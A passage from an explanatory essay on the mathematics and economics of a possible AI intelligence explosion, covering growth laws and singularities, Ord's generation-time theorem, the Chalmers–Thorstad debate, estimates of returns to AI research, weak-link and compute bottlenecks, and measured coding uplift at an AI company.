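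The table compares four growth laws, all starting from a capability of 1 that is growing at 25 percent a year. The third is a version of $A\log A$ with 1 added to the logarithm, which would otherwise be zero at the start.

| $dA/dt$ | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000,000 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25\sqrt{A}$ | 17.3 | 245 | 7,992 | None |
| $0.25A$ | 9.2 | 27.6 | 55.3 | None |
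| $0.25A(1 + \ln A)$ | 4.8 | 8.3 | 10.8 | None |
| $0.25A^2$ | 3.6 | 3.996 | 3.999996 | After 4 years |

The gap between the second and third rows should matter far more to someone who cares about reaching a million than the gap between the third and fourth. The third law has no singularity, but it reaches a million 44 years before the exponential.

Ord suggests one way that growth like $A\log A$ could happen. If $A$ is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to $\log A$, the two effects multiply to give $A\log A$. He notes that Kurzweil also preferred this form, because it is hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But in equations of this kind, the zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Even $A(\log A)^{1.01}$ is enough for a singularity, and a slight tendency for ideas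 to get harder to find would push growth below this zone. The zone widens because AI systems arrive one after another.

### Progress in generations

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, each round of feedback takes time. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from a speaker to a microphone 30 metres away, so the feedback howl builds in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI the steps can last months or years, because a developer has to design, train and test a system before it can help develop its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

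Suppose first that every generation takes one year and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years. Under the continuous version of this rule, $dA/dt = A^2$, capability reaches infinity after one year. With yearly generations it never does, whatever finite amount each generation adds, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. The same is true if generation times vary but never fall below a fixed minimum, however short.

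A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, which can happen if they keep getting shorter. Write $T_n$ for the length of the $n$th generation and $A_n$ for the capability at the end of it. Ord's theorem is that a singularity occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The sum $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$ is finite. He names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone can complete infinitely many steps.
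- $A_n$ eventually passes every finite level.

Both conditions are necessary. If the sum of the generation times is infinite, only finitely many generations are complete by any given date, so capability is still finite. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many generations cannot take it past that bound. Together the conditions are sufficient, because if the sum is finite and capability has no upper bound, all the generations finish by some date, and capability has passed every level by then.

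Generations can shrink towards zero length and still fail the first condition. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and there is no singularity. If the $n$th generation lasts $1/n^{1.01}$ years, which is hardly any shorter, the sum is about 100 years. The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding 1 in each generation is more than enough, since even adding $1/n$ in the $n$th generation meets it.

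Ord uses two examples to show how sharp the boundary is. They also show how little it may matter to anyone living through the change. In the first, the $n$th generation lasts $1/n$ years and multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after just over two years it is a number with 620 digits, but this process never reaches a singularity. In the second, the $n$th generation lasts $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ to capability. After two years capability has gained about 2, and nothing dramatic happens for decades, but this process does end in a singularity.

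Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, which also depends on how much each generation adds. If every generation lasts a year and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and six weeks, and it keeps halving. There is still no singularity, because the generations are not getting shorter. A shrinking doubling time is evidence only of super-exponential growth, and the same is true of a rising growth rate. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and continued this way, Ord calculates that it would follow a curve of about $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is finite at every date.

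Human population growth has followed a curve that leads to an impossible singularity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures that went to infinity in 2026, and mostly as a joke they gave the date as Friday 13 November. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with figures up to 2023 and found that growth since about 1700 does follow such a curve, with the singularity now in 2030. But population could never have followed the curve to its end. One reason, given in the essay *1960*, is that a population can't more than double each generation, even in ideal conditions. The exact limit is debatable, but doubling every 25 years is growth of only 2.8 percent a year. The curve would require the time between generations to approach zero, which is impossible because children need years to grow up.

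### Solomonoff's doublings, with a floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an AI version of the same problem. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the number of researchers would double and the halving time would drop to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same money would buy still more artificial researchers. In his equations, computing power becomes infinite after 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on annual spending. The 11-year figure assumes spending of $10 million a year at a time when $100 million would buy enough machines to match the whole human computer science community.

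Ord gives a simpler version. Suppose AI researchers keep computing speeds doubling, and that each doubling also makes the researchers themselves twice as fast. If one doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the next half a year, and the total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Both conditions of the theorem hold, so a singularity occurs at the end of year four. Capability reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, as in the $r = 2$ example.

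The weak point is the assumption that doublings can become arbitrarily short. By the end of the four years, researchers would have to design, build and install new computers in a second, and then in a millionth of a second. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops can already take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it. But those tools are a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and he expects the gains from rewriting them to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades.

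The singularity disappears if the doubling time cannot fall below one month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth, which would have taken about three weeks, now takes a month, as does every doubling after it. At the end of year four, when capability in the original model becomes infinite, it has doubled only six times here, to 64. From then on it grows by a factor of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ every year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

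Whether people can keep up depends on how long they need to adapt compared with how long capability takes to double. If adapting takes $H$ years and doubling takes $D$ years, capability grows by a factor of $2^{H/D}$ while they adapt. With a doubling time of two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, it grows 1.4-fold during a corn farmer's one-year trial and 32-fold during ten years of training. People have managed with change of that size in computing. With a doubling time of one month, capability grows 4,096-fold during the one-year trial, which would hardly differ from infinite growth for people trying to keep up.

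This ratio can cause trouble even if progress isn't exponential. Ord points out that AI might make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. A decade of progress would then happen every year, and a century of progress would happen during a ten-year training. Solomonoff similarly asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. He thought the slow introduction of past technologies had given society time to understand and adjust to them, but that it had still used nuclear energy badly.

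The time people need to adapt might shrink too. Solomonoff hoped that intelligent machines would help by explaining each new technology in terms people could follow and predicting its effects on society. I doubt this would be enough to keep pace with a monthly doubling, because understanding a new crop does not make the harvest come sooner.

### Ceilings and phases

A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can grow. There may also be limits on how high it can go, and Ord lists several candidates. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Nearby resources are finite, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chips and neural networks may fall well short of what physics allows. Training data may be missing for some skills, particularly those that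 nobody can put into words. The first system to improve itself may also have flaws that stop the process early. Jafari and colleagues use a data centre's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth to calculate caps on how fast its AI could improve.

Any of these would prevent a literal infinity. Solomonoff had already said that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on the subject believes capability will become infinite. But a model that is wrong about the end can still be right about most of the growth before it. An exponential describes the early growth of bacteria in a dish well, although the dish eventually fills up. A model with a singularity could also be useful over a large range of capability if the ceiling is far above the starting point. The important question is how far above, and we can't answer it from the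 mathematics.

Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into a sequence he finds plausible, assuming each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor. Progress begins as an exponential at the speed of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed. Capability then approaches its ceiling and levels off. The last two phases together form a logistic curve, the same shape that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn's share of farmland.

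If each generation instead added a fixed amount, growth at machine speed would be linear. It would still be much faster than before, but the percentage growth rate would fall each year.

With the one-month floor, the middle of such a sequence could be very brief. Suppose the ceiling is about a million times the starting level, which is 20 doublings. The first six take almost four years, and the other fourteen take fourteen months, or somewhat longer if progress slows near the top. Most of the explosion's duration would be its slow early part, and a new rule or training programme begun in year four might not be ready until the explosion was over. If the ceiling were only 100 times the starting level, reaching it would take fewer than seven doublings, and the floor would hardly matter.

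### Singularities that come from the measure

All of this treats capability as a number, but there is no agreed way to measure it. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 points on the standard Elo scale corresponds to tenfold odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78 percent a year. Whether AI progress is exponential, or faster than exponential, can therefore depend entirely on the units.

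Whether there is a singularity depends much less on the units. If capability passes every finite level by some date, its logarithm does too, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. Ord calls two measures similar when one grows without limit exactly when the other does, so a singularity in one is always a singularity in the other.

A measure can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Suppose an engineer tracks how many tasks a system completes, on average, between failures. If it fails on 1 percent of tasks, the figure is 100. At 0.1 percent it is 1,000, and if the system stops failing altogether, the figure is infinite. Its success rate, meanwhile, has gone from 99 to 99.9 to 100 percent, and the system may be no better than before at anything else. Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, meaning one that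 disappears when they describe the same thing differently. For decades they were unsure whether the edge of a black hole was a real singularity, until they established that the infinity there came from the choice of coordinates.

Ord warns that a widely used measure of AI progress has this property. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time. Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail, so Ord takes an infinite time horizon to mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. Such a model might still be bad at learning on the job or at having original ideas. Computing efficiency has a similar limitation, because unlimited computing power would solve many problems but might not help much where there is no clear way to check whether an answer is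 good.

This matters for the claim that machines would take over from people in deciding outcomes. A lawyer loses work to software when the software offers clients better value for drafting contracts, and that can happen when no measure of progress is doing anything unusual. If a measure leaves out something clients pay for, it could also go to infinity while the lawyer's job stays safe.

The choice of measure also affects what observers can learn during an explosion. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of growth, and weak growth at one stage can be offset at another. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, although an exponent above 1 would be some evidence for a singularity. Generation time is easier to observe, because a company knows when it started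 and finished training each model. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

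## When AI that improves AI would keep accelerating

The first of the four premises is that AI systems help build better AI systems. Progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate as a result, because each new system could improve on the last by a smaller margin. For acceleration to last, each improvement has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Philosophers have debated whether to expect this based on what intelligence is, and economists have tried to measure it from the history of research.

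### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out Good's argument as a series of premises in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest in building the next system, stops the designers from using their abilities.

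The last step is the explosion that Good described. It assumes that more intelligent designers can build proportionately more intelligent machines, so each machine surpasses its predecessor by at least the same ratio. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gain started at 10 percent but halved with each generation, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

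Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns of this sort may be the most serious obstacle within the technology itself. He replies that a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 percent. As evidence, he says that the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing of importance. He adds that the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Even if returns did diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the same effects.

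Chalmers's argument also doesn't require a general notion of intelligence. It requires only one ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would then explode only if they increased along with programming ability. Chalmers leaves open how closely different abilities are correlated.

### Thorstad's objection

Another philosopher, David Thorstad, objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the Turing example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that gains would stay proportional through dozens of later generations. He also thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they did not design a computer.

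A similar gap appears in current AI systems. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can get better. It distinguishes the agent from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to the agent. In one method, a model writes solutions to problems, a filter keeps the good ones, and training on those makes the model better at such problems, but the training procedure stays the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that a more capable agent is not necessarily better at producing further improvements. Rising scores on ordinary tasks therefore do not by themselves establish proportionality.

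Thorstad expects diminishing returns mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI researchers would face it too.

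He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings and weather forecasts. This evidence is weaker because the choice of units can determine whether growth is linear, as it does with chess ratings.

Thorstad places the burden of proof on anyone who predicts rapid growth over many orders of magnitude, and Chalmers's example does not meet it. But research doesn't have to slow down as problems get harder if the number of researchers grows fast enough. AI could supply the extra researchers itself, which drug companies and farmers could not do. The outcome then depends on whether the added researchers speed up research more than the harder problems slow it down.

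### The threshold

The research equation of the economist Charles Jones, which Ord used to explain super-exponential growth, contains both effects. Dividing it by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

As before, $A$ is software efficiency, $L$ is research labour, $\delta$ is its productivity, $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work, and $\beta$ accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. If $\beta$ is 0.8, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate that the same researchers achieve to 57 percent of what it was.

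When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $L$ doubles whenever $A$ does. The growth rate then becomes 1.52 × 0.57 = 0.87 times what it was, and progress slows. In general, each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$ and the time to the next doubling by $2^{\beta-\lambda}$. Progress therefore keeps accelerating if the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are above 1. (From here on, $r$ always means this ratio, and not the exponent in $dA/dt = kA^r$.)

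Economists can estimate $r$ from periods when people did the research. If software efficiency grows at a constant rate while research effort also grows, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty. The equation then implies that $A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain that the returns are 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

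One of Thorstad's own examples shows how research can get much harder while $r$ stays high. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, so companies had to put in about 18 times as much labour and capital to keep chip capacity doubling every two years. That is just over four doublings of effort for about 21 doublings of capacity, so $r$ was about 5. If better chips had done the research themselves, semiconductors would have passed the threshold easily. But high returns may not last. Thorstad also reports that most forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade or thought it already had, partly because transistors were approaching the size of atoms.

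### Speed on either side of the threshold

As with the exponent in the growth equation, a value of $r$ above 1 does not guarantee rapid change. The table shows four cases in which AI does all the research and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. The last column gives the date of the mathematical singularity, if there is one.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain | Years to infinity |
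|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 15% longer | 20 | 101 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | The same | 10 | 20 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

In the third row, the doublings take 12 months, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 and so on. Their total length in years is

$$1 + 2^{-0.1} + 2^{-0.2} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-0.1}} \approx 14.9$$

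For most of that time, the acceleration is gentle. A student who starts ten years of training when the process begins would see a thousandfold gain after seven and a half years, instead of the ten it would take under steady exponential growth. Ord's point about generation time also applies, since real doublings cannot keep getting shorter without limit.

The pace depends on more than the returns to research. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $r$ is 2, as in the bottom row, but the model reaches infinity after 3.4 years instead of 5.3, because the speed-up depends on the difference between the two exponents, not their ratio. The starting pace matters even more. If the first doubling took one month, every figure in the table would shrink to a twelfth, and the 15 years in the third row would become 15 months.

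Change can also be fast when $r$ is below the threshold. Suppose $r$ is 0.75, as in the top row, but automation suddenly gives a company ten times as much research labour. With $\lambda = 0.6$, progress becomes four times as fast, and the next doubling takes three months instead of twelve. Each doubling after that takes 15 percent longer than the last, so there is no explosion, but software efficiency still grows a thousandfold in about five years. For someone partway through years of training, this slowing process would be more disruptive than the accelerating one in the third row.

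### Estimates of the returns

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) assume that AI has completely taken over AI research, so no task has to wait for a person. They ask whether better software alone would keep the process going. Their estimates of the returns range from 1, which is exactly the threshold, to 4, which is well above the fastest case in the table.

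AI could speed up its own development by improving software, chip design or chip production. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a feedback loop for each. Most of the quantitative work concerns the software loop because software could improve without waiting for new factories.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates and adds a new one. The published ones include estimates for computer vision in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and for chess programs in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

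| Source | Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

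Most of the central estimates are above 1, but in four of the six rows the range extends well below it. Ho and Whitfill attribute much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Researchers in these fields also had increasing computing power during the years studied, so part of the progress attributed to labour may have come from bigger experiments. If so, the returns would be lower in a period when AI labour grew but the stock of chips did not.

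### Tasks that only people can do

Eth and Davidson assume full automation, but AI might take over research one task at a time. Thorstad argues that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this idea to economic growth. They call the slow parts weak links and argue that they limit explosive growth.

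How much a weak link holds research back depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, as a recipe needs its ingredients. If it is higher, a team that is short of human judgement can partly compensate by having AI run more analyses. Tadepalli, whose model works in almost the same way as Jones and Tonetti's, shows that when AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, research output can never exceed

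$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where $L$ is what the human researchers would produce without AI. This is the limit even if AI does its own share of the tasks in unlimited quantities. Tadepalli's preferred value for $\sigma$ is 0.61, which comes from a model of how AI automation would affect the economy.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up if $\sigma = 0$ | Maximum speed-up if $\sigma = 0.61$ |
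|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 366 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 |

These figures are for research effort. Progress would speed up by less because some work would be duplicated. The middle column contains Thorstad's tenfold limit, but the limit is far higher if tasks can partly replace each other. The limit also rises in both columns as AI learns to do more of the work. The tasks that people must still do prevent an explosion only if their share shrinks too slowly.

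So the reply to the weak-links argument depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. If AI could not do the last 10 percent of research for twenty years, progress would eventually slow to the pace that human researchers allow. If the share left to humans kept halving every year, the limit it places on progress would rise about sixfold a year with $\sigma = 0.61$, and people might never become the main constraint.

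### Two thresholds

Standard models of research add up all research labour into a single number. Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI, objects that this implies enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Under these models, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

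An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 100. Even if AI learned every task at the company, total output could not exceed that of 200 researchers until the software became more efficient.

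Each condition has its own version of $r$. Efficiency returns are how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Capability returns are how many times the human limit from the last table doubles for the same increase in effort. Both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating, and the smaller of the two eventually sets the rate of acceleration. Tadepalli finds that the model also reaches a mathematical singularity in this case.

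Staff numbers at leading AI companies, which stand in for research effort, have recently doubled about every 9.7 months. Tadepalli combines four estimates of software progress to get a doubling of efficiency about every 9 months. Dividing 9.7 by 9 gives estimated returns of about 1.07 for efficiency.

The four estimates of software progress differ widely, though. The highest, a 3.2-fold gain in efficiency each year, is inferred from the falling price of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The lowest, 9 percent a year, comes from a study that retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. That study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. Without those changes, the gain over the whole period was 2.6-fold. The highest estimate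 alone would give returns of 1.4, and the lowest alone would give 0.1. The low figure deserves some weight because a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep getting gains that depend on ever larger training runs.

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of its growth to software and the rest to more computing power. To work out how much research consists of long tasks, Tadepalli uses the 96 tasks in METR's tests that skilled people completed under timed conditions, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This yields capability returns of 3.45.

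This calculation makes the doubtful assumptions that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and that length is what makes a research task hard for AI. Some short tasks may be hard to automate for other reasons. An experienced researcher might take ten minutes to choose which of two projects to drop, but would rely on years of watching projects fail. If many research tasks are like this, the human share will shrink more slowly than time horizons suggest.

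To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the inputs.

| | Preferred estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor to support a precise probability. A more robust result is that efficiency is usually the tighter constraint, because it has the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

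The interval for efficiency covers very different futures. The following examples assume full automation, $\lambda = 0.6$ and, again, a first doubling of 12 months. At returns of 1.07, software efficiency would become infinite in about 37 years, so a person could train and spend most of a career before the acceleration became extreme. At 2.52, it would take four and a half years. At 0.45, each doubling would take about two thirds longer than the one before.

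The model also omits things that could push the answer either way. It treats AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions as merely more efficient at that task, which may understate its effect. It assumes people always keep some share of the tasks, so it does not apply to full automation. It includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not what they would need for their experiments.

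### Whether experiments would run short

Testing a new idea for training AI models usually requires training a model. If software improvements gave a company a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. This is the compute-bottleneck objection, and it could apply even if AI could do every research task.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experiments to the research equation. Research effort now depends on both labour and computing power, with an elasticity of substitution between the two. (This is a different $\sigma$ from the one between research tasks.) Three cases follow:

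- If $\sigma$ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough that the old condition applies, and $r$ must exceed 1.
- If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the threshold is higher. When computing power has a weight of one third in research, for example, $r$ must exceed 1.5.
- If $\sigma$ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

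They estimated $\sigma$ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so if companies can easily replace staff with it, they should have bought much more of it per employee. The first estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee. On this estimate, the bottleneck would not prevent an explosion.

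The second estimate accounted for the growing size of AI models. Some ideas may need testing at close to full scale, and such tests use more computing power as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-full-scale experiments a company could run. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. In the model $\sigma$ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

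The same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need from their computers. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. The first version has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and it changed it completely.

For the second version, Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divided their computing power, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-full-scale experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Both versions also rely on headcounts that mix researchers with other staff,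 and on wages partly inferred from job advertisements.

Even if $\sigma$ is below 1, the limit on research effort might be high. Suppose that labour and computing power start out with equal weight in research. With $\sigma = 0.5$, unlimited AI labour could only double research effort. With $\sigma = 0.8$ it could raise effort 16-fold, and with $\sigma = 0.9$ it could raise it 512-fold. Acceleration would still end in each case, but with $\sigma = 0.9$ software could improve enormously first. Knowing only that $\sigma$ is below 1 therefore doesn't tell us much about how far AI would get before it ran short of experiments.

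Another reply, which does not depend on prices, is that more researchers, or better ones, can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. Whitfill and Wu include this benefit in their model but treat it as constant, so it does not change the conditions for an explosion. If AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the number of useful experiments the same chips could run would keep growing, and the ceiling would rise. But small tests would miss ideas whose effects appear only at large scale, and the study that retrained older models suggests that such ideas have been important.

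Better data would help more here than further argument about the equations, and Ho and Whitfill want experiments to help settle the matter. An AI company could give comparable research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. If a team with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress as the others, computing power would look like a mild bottleneck. If it made a tenth as much, adding AI researchers without adding chips would probably achieve little.

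## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

If AI already helps to build better AI, the companies developing it should be speeding up. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code entering its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But faster coding does not speed up research by the same factor, and model improvement may speed up by more or less than research does. Estimates therefore depend heavily on whether a study measures the speed of coding, research or model improvement.

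### From more code to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this might mean for their research. Kwa estimates "researcher uplift", $U$. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. Suppose that researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time on coding before AI, that their code output has since grown by a factor of $M$, and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, then gives

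$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Kwa sets $\beta$ at one half, so $U$ is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Cobb-Douglas assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other things, such as ideas and discussion. Kwa also tried other values of the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ between coding and the rest of a researcher's work.

| $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
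|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If $\sigma$ is low, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move their time to other work, so their code output could have grown eightfold only if AI made each hour of coding vastly more productive. If $\sigma$ is high, they code nearly all day, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. The uplift hardly depends on $\sigma$ here, which is partly luck, because changing $\sigma$ has almost no effect on it when $M$ is near $e^2$, or about 7.4.

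With $\sigma = 0$, code output could never have more than doubled. The eightfold rise is therefore evidence against the strictest version of the weak-links argument, at least for coding. This holds only if researchers write the extra code because their research needs it, which may not be the case. Kwa gives the example of a tool that METR staff built to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and that nobody would have written by hand.

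AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa takes the middle figure of 1.83, assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. If AI code were 1.5 times as long and half of what remained were worthless, real output would have grown 2.7-fold and the simple formula would give 1.6. But if AI also made all the non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 would become 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

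Research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb that the pace of research is proportional to $U^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $U$ is the uplift and $C$ is the growth in computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.5 makes it about 1.66 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. So on Kwa's central estimate, eight times the code makes research less than twice as fast. The gain would be smaller if experiments were as strict a bottleneck as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implied.

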